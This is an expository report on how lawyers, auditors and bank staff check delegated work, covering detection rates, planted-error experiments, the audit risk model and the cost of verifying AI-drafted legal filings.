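# How lawyers, auditors and bankers check delegated work, and what carries over to reviewing AI output

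## Who checks delegated work, and how checking is measured

In law, auditing and banking, the person responsible for a piece of work often did not do it. A junior lawyer drafts the brief that a partner files in court. Junior auditors test a company's accounts, and a partner gives an opinion on them. A bank clerk enters a payment, and a colleague releases it. All three professions have established ways of checking such work before anyone relies on it. This report calls the person who did the work the *preparer* and the person who checks it the *reviewer*.

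The preparer is increasingly an AI system. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, cites surveys in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in a year, and organization-wide use reached roughly 40% in 2026. Williams also found that the New York court system's rules and guidance on AI rely throughout on a single safeguard, requiring a person to review the output carefully. How much protection this gives depends on how well people review, which researchers were measuring long before generative AI existed.

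### Three chains of delegation

In a law firm, an associate (a salaried lawyer below the rank of partner) researches a question and drafts the filing. A partner reads, corrects and signs the draft, and signing it carries its own duties. The partner receives finished prose with citations to cases, statutes and evidence. The partner can look up every cited case in a legal database and compare the facts with the client's documents, but the draft does not normally include a record of the associate's searches or a list of the cases the associate read and left out.

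Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, asked four lawyers to describe step by step how they review a legal answer, and their accounts were similar. They break the text into separate assertions, on paper or in their heads, and check each one against the source if they have it. They also check whether each correct assertion is relevant and whether the answer leaves out anything critical in the source. Four lawyers is a tiny sample, but the steps fit what the American Bar Association expects of lawyers who use AI. According to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*, the association's Formal Opinion 512 calls on lawyers to review AI output before submitting it to a court. They must correct misstatements of law and fact, misleading arguments and any failure to include controlling authority (law the court has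 to follow).

Audit firms have a longer chain of review. Staff auditors carry out the tests, a senior reviews their work, a manager reviews it again, and the engagement partner, who has primary responsibility for the audit, reviews the most important parts. Bamber and Ramsay (2001) estimate in *Workpaper Reviews* that reviewing takes up more than half of an audit manager's hours.

The reviewer in an audit receives a *workpaper*, the record an auditor keeps of a test, its evidence and its conclusion. *AS 1215*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, requires workpapers to show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. They must also have enough detail for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did and found. If the team inspected a selection of invoices,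 the workpapers must identify which ones, for example by giving the starting invoice and the interval between picks, so a reviewer with doubts can go back to the same evidence. On significant matters, the team must also keep information that contradicts its final conclusion.

Supervisors follow a companion standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1201*. They must evaluate whether staff performed and documented the work, whether the procedures achieved their objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions. The partner may get help with this but remains fully responsible, and has to look personally at the documentation of significant findings.

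Of the three professions, banking has the shortest chain of review. In the wire room, the office that sends large payments, an operator enters the payment order and a second employee verifies it before it goes to the Federal Reserve's Fedwire system. The second employee sees the payee, account and amount on a screen. According to *Funds Transfer Operations (Wire Room)*, a page of the handbook that US bank examiners use, that employee checks the order for accuracy and proper authorization. Banks should keep records to check against, including recordings of telephoned requests. They also call customers back, use code words and hold corporate customers' resolutions authorizing particular employees to order payments.

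Banks have to check a wire transfer before they send it, because they can't take the payment back. The FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2024), an examination guide from the US agency that insures bank deposits, describes Fedwire settlement as immediate, final and irrevocable, for any amount from $1 to just under $1 billion. Examiners who use the guide consider whether different people grant access to the system, enter payments and approve them, and whether staff have dollar limits. If a small bank has too few people to separate these duties completely, the guide suggests rotating duties and adding internal reviews.

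The bank approver has the easiest comparison to make, because the customer's request specifies the payment and the approver can check it field by field. A forged request would pass that check, which is one reason for the call-backs. The audit reviewer follows a trail of evidence. The partner reading a brief has to compare it with a whole body of law, without a list of what the brief should contain.

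### Errors that a reader can see

Williams divides the mistakes in AI-assisted legal drafts into two kinds, and the division applies to human drafts too. An *error of commission* is something wrong in the text, such as a made-up citation, a misquoted source or a misstated ruling. A reviewer can check it against the record. An *error of omission* is something missing, such as a controlling case or a material fact, and nothing in the text shows that it is missing. Williams argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work, and that reviewing the output therefore cannot discharge the lawyer's duty "even in principle".

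Williams's argument is a little too strong, because a reviewer can sometimes find an omission without repeating the whole search. Enguehard and colleagues give an example in which someone asked about the payment terms in a services contract. The answer correctly gave 45 days for paying an invoice but left out that the supplier could suspend its services if the customer fell behind. A reviewer with the contract could find the omission by reading the clauses on payment. A plan also helps, because an audit reviewer who knows which tests the team meant to run will notice if one is missing. Williams's argument holds best where the material is open-ended, as in legal research, and the reviewer does have to search again.

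Audit researchers also distinguish mechanical errors from conceptual ones. In *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010) define *mechanical errors* as wrong computations or numbers copied incorrectly from elsewhere in the file. *Conceptual errors* are misapplied audit procedures, or misread results that lead the auditor to omit further work the results called for.

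Anyone can find a mechanical error by adding up the column again or comparing two pages, but a conceptual error can remain even when all the arithmetic is correct. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company has left debts off its books, and tests this by picking items from the list of debts the company recorded. Every figure in the workpaper may be right, but the test could not have found a missing debt, and a reviewer has to think about what the test was for to notice this.

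An error of commission can be in plain view and still be hard to find. For example, a brief may cite a real case for a point that the case does not support. Looking up the case name will not expose the error, so the reviewer has to read the case and understand the argument it is supposed to support. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of how well AI models verify citations, warns that tools which only confirm that a case exists would miss such errors.

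### Counting what a reviewer finds

The *detection rate* is the share of errors that a reviewer finds. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are errors. If a draft contains 20 errors and the reviewer flags 12 of them, along with 3 passages that are fine, the detection rate is 60% (12 of 20) and precision is 80% (12 of 15).

| | Actually wrong | Actually fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 3 | 15 |
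| Not flagged | 8 | the rest of the draft | |
| Total | 20 | | |

The reviewer found 12 of the 20 errors, a detection rate of 60%. Of the 15 passages the reviewer flagged, 12 contained real errors, so precision is 80%. Eight errors remain even if the preparer fixes everything the reviewer found. The 3 false alarms take up some time, and they could do harm if the preparer "corrects" passages that were right.

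*Recall* is the detection rate applied to a search. When lawyers go through a company's email for documents that they must hand over in a lawsuit, recall is the share of the relevant documents that they find. High precision, which is the share of the retrieved documents that are relevant, is easy to mistake for high recall. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched a collection of documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. Their precision was 79%, so the search must have seemed to be going well.

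*Agreement* is how often two reviewers who check the same material independently reach the same answer. Counting every item they agree on can mislead when few items are wrong. If 20 of 1,000 payments are wrong, someone who approves them all without looking will agree with a perfect reviewer on 980, or 98%. It is often more useful to measure the share of one reviewer's flagged items that the other also flagged. Grossman and Cormack report that when two equally competent teams sort documents for a lawsuit, one team will mark as relevant no more than about 70% of the documents the other marks as relevant. They attribute this to relevance being a matter of judgment, so neither team has necessarily done a bad job.

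Reviewers can agree closely and still be wrong. Two partners who read the same brief and do no research of their own can agree completely and miss the same relevant case that it omits.

### Learning the true detection rate

The example started from a known total of 20 errors, but in an office nobody knows the total. The reviewer can work out the precision by going through the 15 flags with the preparer. The 8 missed errors stay unknown until a court, a regulator or a customer finds them, and some are never found. Gold and colleagues cite the PCAOB's inspection reports as evidence that errors survive review inside audit firms. These reports cannot give the detection rate, because the inspectors do not know how many errors the reviewers caught before the inspection.

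The figures firms do have are poor substitutes. A reviewer may accept nearly every draft unchanged because the preparer is reliable or because the reviewer is lenient, as Williams points out, and the acceptance rate doesn't show which. Reviewers' own confidence is not much help either. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found that staff and senior auditors were overconfident in their judgments about workpaper errors, with no difference between the two ranks or between mechanical and conceptual errors.

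Researchers get around the problem by planting a known number of errors in a set of workpapers or a draft and counting how many reviewers find. Audit researchers have long relied on this method. According to a summary by Gold and colleagues, reviewers rarely find more than half of the planted errors, even in highly simplified exercises. In one somewhat more realistic experiment, reviewers found fewer than 50% of the errors overall, although those who specialized in the client's industry found 75% of the errors common in that industry.

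Planting errors also helps when natural ones are scarce. Enguehard and colleagues tested an automated checker on an AI system's answers to 150 questions about contracts. The AI system made so few mistakes that the team had to add 20 wrong or partly wrong answers by hand.

The method's weakness is its lack of realism. The researcher invents the mistakes, which may be more frequent than in ordinary work, and participants usually know they are being studied. A rate measured this way may well overstate how often reviewers normally catch mistakes.

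The alternative is to have experts redo the work and compare the results, which auditors call *reperformance*. This can reveal omissions, and the errors it finds are ones the preparer actually made. In document searches, Grossman and Cormack call the experts' decisions a gold standard, meaning the best available determination of which documents are relevant. Redoing everything costs about as much as the original job, so they recommend redoing only a sample.

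The experts also make mistakes. Since two competent teams agree on about 70% at best, even an excellent search will score only about 70% when measured against another team's decisions. Grossman and Cormack conclude that nobody can know a search's exact recall, and that two recall figures are comparable only if they were measured against the same gold standard.

Review of written analysis is even harder to measure, because a brief has no fixed list of authorities it should have cited, whereas a collection of emails contains a fixed number of relevant documents, even if people argue about which ones they are. Researchers can still give reviewers many drafts with planted errors and measure what they catch. The results would be useful, although an average over many briefs will not tell a partner whether a particular one is sound. Williams takes a stronger position, saying that statistical methods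 do not apply to a generated document. Williams also found that existing studies of legal AI tools report how often the tools fail but do not measure how likely anyone is to notice.

Most of the older evidence comes from people checking other people's work. An audit manager can ask a senior why a test came out as it did, and may have reviewed that senior's work for years. Gold and colleagues list familiarity with the preparer among the factors that affect detection rates. A reviewer of AI output may have little to go on besides a fluent draft. So for each kind of check, we need to find out which conditions make it work and whether they still hold when the preparer is an AI system.

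## Deciding how closely to check

A reviewer who checked everything thoroughly would often need about as long as the preparer did, so professionals check some work more closely than other work. Auditors have a formal method for deciding how much to check. Lawyers have a more general duty, and their professional bodies and the courts are now working out what it requires when the preparer is an AI system.

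### The audit risk model

*Audit risk* is the chance that an auditor approves financial statements that contain a serious error. PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) relates it to three other risks:

- *Inherent risk* is the chance that a figure is seriously wrong before anyone has checked it. An estimate of future losses on loans is more likely to be wrong than a bank balance.
- *Control risk* is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or catch the error.
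- *Detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's work also misses it.

Inherent risk and control risk depend on the company, so the auditor can only estimate them. The auditor can reduce detection risk by doing more work or better work. Auditors often write the relationship as a multiplication:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, includes numbers that show how to use this. Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. The auditor assumes the worst about inherent risk and sets it at 100%, but thinks the company's controls would catch a serious error about half the time, so control risk is 50%. The detection risk the auditor can allow is then:

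0.05 ÷ (1.00 × 0.50) = 0.10, or 10%

For example, if 100 companies all have a serious error in the same account and their own controls catch it at 50 of them, the error remains at the other 50. An auditor who accepts missing it at 5 of the 100 has to catch it at 45 of those 50, a detection rate of 90%. If the controls caught nothing, the auditor would need a rate of 95%, and if they caught nine errors in ten, 50% would be enough.

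Auditors can also divide their own work into layers, for example by comparing this year's figures with last year's and then testing individual transactions. If the comparison would miss a serious error 30% of the time, the transaction tests in this example can miss a third of the serious errors that get past it, because 0.05 ÷ (1.00 × 0.50 × 0.30) is about 0.33.

The multiplication only works if the layers fail independently. If two partners share a blind spot, the second reading adds much less protection than the formula suggests. The PCAOB also warns that the model is not an exact formula. It assumes that auditors hardly ever overlook or misjudge an error in something they have examined. That looks optimistic, because workpaper reviewers in the planted-error experiments rarely found more than half of the errors.

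### Which errors matter

The model is about serious errors, so auditors need to decide what counts as serious. They call an error *material* if it could matter to the people who rely on the accounts. The PCAOB's *Consideration of Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010) takes its definition from the US Supreme Court, which held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly changing the overall picture. To plan the work, the auditor has to turn this definition into a specific amount of money.

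The auditor then sets a lower amount, called *tolerable misstatement*, for individual accounts, to leave room for small errors that add up. For example, an auditor might set materiality at $1 million for the whole company and tolerable misstatement at $600,000 for unpaid customer invoices. A $700,000 invoice could exceed that limit by itself, so the auditor would examine it individually and might only sample the smaller ones.

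Auditors should set a lower threshold for an account if smaller errors there would influence investors, as they might with deals between a company and its own directors. But the PCAOB concedes that it usually isn't practical to design tests for errors that are material only because of their nature, not their size.

This makes materiality hard to apply to legal work, where many of the worst errors are of that sort. An invented case is unacceptable even if the other 29 citations in the brief are real. A reviewer can still use the underlying idea by giving the closest check to the statements the client or the court will rely on.

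### The standard for lawyers

Like the audit model, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) varies the amount of checking with the risk. Williams explains that, under the opinion, how much to verify depends on the AI tool and the specific task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

New York's court system adopted its own AI policy, 22 NYCRR Part 161, effective June 1, 2026. Under the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), lawyers and parties may use AI to prepare court papers and should not have to disclose it. The order also includes a model rule, which individual courts may adopt, requiring anyone who files an AI-assisted paper to "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no made-up cases, statutes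 or other material. Their signature certifies that they did so. A notice from the New York State Unified Court System (2026) presented this as a requirement for all attorneys who use AI, although the order leaves the choice to each court.

The model rule is stricter than Opinion 512 about invented material, because it has no equivalent of tolerable misstatement. However, the signature certifies only a review for fabrication. A lawyer could confirm that every case in a brief is real and still leave out the case that decides the matter. Opinion 512 and the ordinary rules of professional conduct have to cover such omissions.

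Williams argues that lawyers lack the evidence to follow such rules well. To decide how far to rely on a tool, they would need to know how often it fails, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. Existing studies cover only how often tools fail. The New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available, and a guide for legal aid organizations tells them to work out their own error rates.

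A lawyer's own experience with a tool may not be enough to decide how closely to check its output. Williams describes a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarize short documents and now has it draft arguments from a large set of long ones. The tool may be good at one task and bad at the other, and its developer may have changed the model in the meantime. Firm policies don't solve this either. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case that Williams cites, a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm had a written policy of verifying AI output. The policy did not specify how much verification the tool and task required.

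The audit formula shows how much the missing numbers matter. Suppose a partner will accept a 1% chance of filing a brief with an invented citation, and nobody else checks the draft. If the tool invents a citation in one brief out of five, detection risk can be at most 5% (0.01 ÷ 0.20), so the partner must catch the problem in 19 of every 20 affected briefs. If the tool invents one in only one brief out of fifty, catching the problem in half of the affected briefs is enough. The partner may not know which rate applies, and so may not know how closely to check.

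The partner can manage without knowing how often the tool invents citations, though, because someone can look up every citation on the page. Williams accepts that citation checking is a well-defined task with adequate software to support it. The missing evidence is a bigger problem for misread cases and omissions, where a full check may mean repeating the research. Williams suggests that a lawyer in this position could split up the task and use AI only for the parts that can be checked. The lawyer could also do without the tool, or check what can be checked and accept the remaining risk, which may leave the lawyer liable.

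### Whether checking uses up the time saved

All this checking takes time, and using AI was supposed to save time. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that when AI makes legal work more efficient, the need to verify the output by hand grows correspondingly, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. Ramirez (2025), in *The paradox of the value of verification*, gives the idea as a formula:

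net value = efficiency gain − verification cost

Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, expects the verification cost to be high for two reasons. AI models have no built-in connection to the facts, so a lawyer can't assume that anything they produce is true. They are also opaque, so the lawyer can't check an answer by following how the model reached it. As lawyers trust AI with more important work, mistakes become more serious and checking becomes more important. In a later commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis.

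A practitioner disagrees with Yuvaraj in *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, published on the Canadian legal website Slaw. The article argues that AI does not create a new duty, because lawyers already verify junior lawyers' memos, experts' reports and drafts by partners. It says that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing, even with the checking. It also objects that many litigators already cite cases they haven't read, and that Yuvaraj relies on outdated evidence and on general chatbots that nobody should use for legal research.

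A lawyer replying in the comments defends Yuvaraj, pointing out that it can take a long time to establish that a case doesn't exist, because the search never turns anything up. Lawyers who find cases by ordinary research don't have this problem. The lawyer adds that checking for what the AI left out is as much of a burden as checking what it included.

Neither Yuvaraj nor the Slaw article has timed lawyers doing this work, but the disagreement depends on how much of the time saved by AI is spent on checking. Suppose an AI draft saves 5 hours of research and writing and contains 30 citations. If each citation takes 8 minutes to check, the checking takes 4 hours and the lawyer saves 1 hour overall.

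| Minutes per citation | Time to check 30 citations | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| 10 | 5 hours | none |
| 19 | 9.5 hours | −4.5 hours |

Two minutes might be enough to confirm that a case exists and has the right name, but reading enough of it to see whether it supports the argument will often take longer. The 19-minute figure comes from Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, which guesses that checking 25 citations from an AI research task could take eight hours or more. Yuvaraj is clearly right if each check takes 19 minutes, and the Slaw article is clearly right if each takes two. None of these figures includes time to search for missing cases, and an hour of searching would cancel the gain in the 8-minute example.

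The gain also depends on who would otherwise have written the draft. If a junior would have written it and the partner would have spent 3 minutes on each citation anyway, AI adds only 5 minutes per citation. The extra checking then takes 2.5 hours and the gain is 2.5 hours, which supports the Slaw article's point that verification is already part of the job. But a lawyer who would have done the research personally would have read the cases along the way, so all 4 hours of checking are extra.

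The stakes can matter even more than the checking time. Suppose that one AI draft in ten contains a serious error and that the 4-hour check catches 90% of these errors. An error in an internal memo might take 10 hours to fix, while one in a court filing might do as much damage as losing 200 hours of work, including penalties and lost clients. The table shows the average gain or loss per draft.

| | No check | Full check |
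|---|---|---|
| Internal memo (an error costs 10 hours) | gain of 4 hours | gain of 0.9 hours |
| Court filing (an error costs 200 hours) | loss of 15 hours | loss of 1 hour |

For the memo, the full check takes more time than it saves, so a quick look at the main points would be more sensible. For the filing, the full check is well worth doing, but the errors it misses use up 2 hours on average, which turns the 1-hour gain into a loss. This is an example of Yuvaraj's paradox. AI would compare better if a human draft also carried a risk of serious error, as the Slaw article says it does.

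Errors in filings are so serious partly because courts penalize them. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking AI-generated briefs because courts have made skipping the check worse for them than doing it. This is plausible, though the continuing cases over invented citations show that penalties don't deter everyone.

Even an accurate calculation by a law firm would leave out the burden on other people. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that people who don't check their AI output enough push that work onto whoever receives the output, including judges and clients. A firm that files an unchecked brief may save 4 hours while its opponent and the judge's staff spend longer than that looking for cases that don't exist.

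### What the reviewer knows about the preparer

The examples above assumed an error rate of one draft in ten. A partner may have a reasonable idea of a junior lawyer's real rate. After a year of working together, the partner might know that the junior is careful with quotations but tends to miss recent decisions, and can check accordingly. Similarly, the PCAOB tells auditors to consider the errors that earlier audits of a company found, and what caused them, when they plan the next audit.

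A junior also asks questions, which can show the partner where a draft might go wrong before the partner reads it. For example, a junior might ask which state's law governs a contract. AI systems can ask questions and express doubt too, but the reviewer needs to know whether those signals are reliable. Williams cites a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues in which language models tended to accept false premises in legal questions, and their confidence did not track their accuracy. Those models are now old, so a reviewer would have to test a current one before relying on how confident it sounds.

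Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published in November 2026, reports that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI system's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's.

The freelance score is an average over many kinds of project, so a partner can't use it to judge how likely a particular brief is to be sound. A firm's own record with a tool is more useful, but Williams warns that tasks can differ in ways a lawyer does not see, as when someone uses a tool adapted to one state's law to draft filings in another. A firm could test a tool on one set of matters, find few errors and reasonably decide to check less, as Opinion 512 allows. The firm might then get worse work on a matter that looked equally difficult, with no warning from the tool.

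Under AS 1101, an auditor who wants to rely on a company's controls, and so assume less than the maximum control risk, needs evidence from testing those controls. A law firm could treat AI drafts similarly. It would start by checking every draft in full and recording errors by task and tool version. It would then reduce checking only for tasks where the record supports it, and return to full checks when the model changes.

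## Reviewing a junior's written analysis: audit, tax and spreadsheets

Checking a piece of analysis in full means reading it, comparing it with the evidence and deciding whether the conclusion follows. Auditors do this more formally than most people, and since at least the 1990s researchers have run experiments on how well they do it. Researchers have run similar experiments with tax advisers and spreadsheet users.

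### An audit review, step by step

Junior auditors often search for unrecorded liabilities, which are debts that the company left off its books. The junior takes a list of payments the company made after the end of the year, picks out the large ones and reads the invoices for them. If the company paid in January for work that a supplier did in December, the debt should have been in December's accounts.

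*Coaching Today's Auditors* describes an experiment in which 132 audit seniors from an international firm reviewed a workpaper of this kind. A fictional junior called Sam had concluded that the company's debts to suppliers were understated by $194,318, which was more than the $150,000 the team could tolerate. Each senior received Sam's workpaper, the list of payments, the list of recorded debts and several invoices. A review like this usually goes as follows:

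1. The reviewer reads the purpose of the test and Sam's conclusion, to know what the evidence has to support.
2. The reviewer traces figures in the workpaper back to the invoices and compares the supplier, date and amount.
3. The reviewer reperforms part of the work, for example by adding up the total again, or by going through the list of payments to see whether Sam tested every one above the threshold.
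4. The reviewer considers whether the results support the conclusion, including whether Sam put each expense in the right year.
5. The reviewer writes review notes, which ask Sam to correct something, explain it or do more testing.
6. Sam replies. The reviewer checks the new work, clears each note and signs off.

The researchers planted three errors, and steps 2 to 4 would each expose one of them. Sam had switched invoice details between items in the sample, had left out a payment above the threshold, and had not noticed that an expense covered two periods. On average, the seniors found 1.17 of the three errors, or 39%. They averaged almost three years of audit experience, and 98% had reviewed workpapers before.

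Two former audit managers then used each senior's notes to rate how much effort the senior had put into helping Sam improve. Seniors with higher ratings found more errors (a correlation of 0.35), though they also took longer. This doesn't prove that coaching makes people better reviewers, because careful people may both coach more and find more errors, and a senior who finds more errors has more to write about.

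### Who finds which errors

Beginners can do much worse than Sam's reviewers. In *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality and Development*, Carrasco (2016) planted eight errors in an investments workpaper and gave it to accounting master's students who averaged about seven weeks of audit experience. The 67 students in the analysis found about one error each. The errors included a proposed correction with the debit and credit reversed, and a year-end valuation that the preparer had signed off without testing.

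Audit firms were moving basic tasks to separate service centers, so Carrasco tested whether people review better after doing the work themselves. Half of the students first prepared a similar workpaper for another client, while the rest reviewed a finished one. Some worked alone, and others shared the room with someone playing an audit manager, who they knew would not review their work. The table shows how many of the five mechanical errors they found on average.

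| | Worked alone | Manager in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed a similar workpaper first | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Prepared a similar workpaper first | 0.26 | 1.14 |

Preparing a workpaper first helped only when the manager was there, and it made no clear difference to the three conceptual errors. Each group had fewer than 20 students, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Rank also affects what reviewers notice. *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance* (Harding and Trotman, 1999) found that staff auditors, the most junior rank, were better than seniors at spotting mechanical errors, while seniors were better at spotting conceptual ones. Ramsay (1994) found the same pattern between seniors and managers. Auditors seem to look more at the reasoning and less at the figures as they rise.

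In one experiment, auditors reviewing workpapers were significantly less accurate when seniors checked only the figures and managers checked only the reasoning, a split the professional literature had recommended. Bamber and Ramsay (1997) tested it on 35 managers and 39 seniors in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*. Half of them looked only for the kind of error assigned to their rank, and half looked for everything. Bamber and Ramsay later reported that those who specialized also took longer. One possible reason for these results is that the two kinds of error are connected, because a wrong figure can be the first sign that someone misapplied a test.

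A second reviewer is still valuable. In Bamber and Ramsay's experiment, a senior's review combined with a manager's was more effective than either alone. When Harding and Trotman combined individual results into pairs, a staff auditor paired with a senior did better than two people of the same rank. These results favor having two people of different ranks each look for everything.

### Familiarity and overconfidence

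*The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity* (Asare and McDaniel, 1996) compared reviewers who knew the preparer with reviewers who didn't. It looked at two kinds of error. A *classification error* is a wrong decision about an item in the sample, such as accepting an invoice with the wrong date. A *conclusion error* is a wrong conclusion about the whole set of items, such as a junior deciding that the account is fine after finding serious errors in 6 of 40 invoices.

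Reviewers who didn't know the preparer redid more of the work but did not find more classification errors, even though reperformance is supposed to be one of the strongest checks. Perhaps they redid items that were already right, or made the same misjudgments as the preparer, in which case redoing the work would not have exposed the errors.

Reviewers who knew the preparer found more conclusion errors on a complex task than those who didn't, but knowing the preparer made no difference on a routine task. Familiarity may help reviewers guess where difficult work has gone wrong.

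Simply sharing an office seems to matter less. The seniors in *Coaching Today's Auditors* felt closer to Sam when Sam worked in their own office instead of abroad, but they found about as many errors either way (1.11 and 1.22 out of 3). Seniors with more experience of auditing and reviewing found more errors, but after allowing for that experience, those who had already reviewed a search for unrecorded liabilities found fewer. Routine may have made them less careful, although this finding was a side result of the experiment.

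Reviewers also overestimate their own accuracy. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* found that seniors were as overconfident as staff. If a well-calibrated reviewer is 90% sure of each of 100 judgments, they will get about 90 right, while an overconfident one might get only 70 right. Overconfidence matters because reviewers decide for themselves when to stop looking and when to ask a colleague.

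Review is difficult partly because the reviewer has to keep so much in mind. Ballou (1996), in *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review in Reducing the Risk*, lists the arithmetic, the consistency of the file, its fit with the rest of the audit, and whether the client and the preparer are competent and honest. Ballou asked reviewers from two international firms to assess a workpaper about an unexpected change in a client's accounts. The danger was that they would accept an innocent explanation from the client when the accounts were wrong.

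A decision aid with general guidance on evaluating this kind of evidence reduced the risk, while telling reviewers to write review notes increased it. When reviewers were given both, the effects offset each other. Ballou suggests that writing the notes used up attention the reviewers needed for other parts of the review. If so, they might do better to think of rival explanations before writing their notes.

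This seems to conflict with the finding that seniors who wrote more helpful notes to Sam found more errors. Ballou's result is better evidence of how writing notes affects a review, at least for this task, because Ballou assigned the instruction to some reviewers and not others, whereas the seniors writing to Sam chose how much to put into their notes.

### How a draft persuades its reviewer

A reviewer sees the evidence the preparer selected, in the order the preparer chose. Preparers also know who will review their work. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (Fargher, Mayorga and Trotman, 2005) found that seniors and managers in public-sector audit adapted both the presentation and the content of their workpapers to suit particular reviewers. They were less aware that their own juniors did the same with them.

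*Evidence, Memory, and Causal Order in a Complex Audit Decision Task* (1998) describes two experiments in which auditors decided whether there was substantial doubt that a client could stay in business. A senior made an initial decision and then documented the evidence, and a partner made the final decision from the senior's file. Seniors' initial decisions biased which evidence they later recognized, and the order of the evidence affected partners' decisions. Even a partner who read the whole file carefully could therefore reach a different decision if the senior had arranged the same evidence differently.

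Tax advisers face extra pressure because the client usually wants a particular answer. Barrick, Cloyd and Spilker (2004), in *The influence of biased tax research memoranda on supervisors' initial judgments*, gave supervisors a case in which the client's preferred tax position had no "realistic possibility" of a successful defense. The supervisors read memos by junior staff, some balanced and some slanted toward their own conclusion.

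When a memo correctly advised against the client's position, supervisors found it more persuasive if it was balanced than if it was slanted. But among slanted memos, they found one that wrongly supported the client's position more persuasive than one that correctly opposed it. Barrick and colleagues also found that supervisors asked for more rework from staff who wrote slanted memos. So the supervisors seem to have noticed the slant, but a slanted memo with the answer the client wanted could still influence their first judgment.

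Gossip about a client can affect a review. Bloomberg BNA reported on an experiment with 119 managers and senior managers from two Big Four accounting firms, who averaged nine years of experience. They all received the same background information on a client's inventory, but their recommendations could differ widely depending on whether they heard that the preparer had found the client's controller (a senior accountant at the company) "extremely pleasant" or arrogant and condescending.

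Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel (2007), in *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation*, matched preparers with reviewers. Preparers who expected a remote, electronic review generally wrote weaker documentation than those who expected to meet the reviewer face to face. The reviewers did not notice the weakness or allow for it, so their judgments were worse too.

### Inspecting spreadsheets

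Spreadsheets are a useful comparison because a reviewer can look at every cell, and it is usually clear afterwards whether a formula was wrong. Panko had 60 students check a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three (*Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, 1999). Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues gave 113 MBA students a one-page spreadsheet, also with eight planted errors (*Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, 1996). Bishop and McDaid planted 42 errors and compared 34 students with 13 professionals, most of them accountants (*An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, 2008).

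| Reviewers | Planted errors | Found by one person | Found by three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 students | 8 | 63% | 83% |
| 113 MBA students | 8 | about 50% | not measured |
| 34 accounting and finance students | 42 | 58% | 81% (calculated) |
| 13 professionals | 42 | 72% | not measured |

Bishop and McDaid counted errors that people corrected, which is a little stricter than counting errors they noticed. They calculated the 81% by pooling the individual corrections of every possible trio of students, who did not work together.

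Three reviewers clearly beat one, but by less than they would if they missed errors independently. In that case, if each missed 37% of the errors, all three would miss the same error about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37), and the group would find about 95%. Panko's groups found 83%. The same calculation gives 93% for Bishop and McDaid's students, compared with an actual 81%. People tend to miss the same difficult errors, so each extra reviewer adds less than the last.

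In Panko's experiment, no group found a new error during its meeting, and one group left out an error that a member had already found. Three people could apparently have done just as well by checking the spreadsheet separately and merging their lists.

Panko and Halverson (1996), in *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?*, discuss what they call Cassandra errors, which a reviewer may spot but be unable to prove to colleagues. In their experiment, students built a spreadsheet alone, in pairs or in fours. Those working alone made errors in 5.6% of cells, and the groups of four in 1.9%. The groups were especially good at avoiding omissions, the errors that reviewers find hardest to see in a finished draft. This suggests involving a second person before the draft exists, for example to agree on what it has to cover.

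Bishop and McDaid also recorded which cells people clicked on. Those who inspected more cells corrected more errors, and the number inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in errors corrected. But people also missed errors in cells they had inspected. One formula flagged spending above 7,000, although the spreadsheet's own instructions gave the limit as 70,000. Nearly all the professionals checked this formula twice, but only 38% of them fixed it, compared with 58% of the students. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the logic so easily that they didn't examine the number. The same problem may explain why Ramsay's managers were worse than seniors at finding mechanical errors.

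In another formula, 46% of the professionals found the error but corrected it wrongly. A reviewer who edits a draft directly can therefore add errors to it, and somebody should check the edits too.

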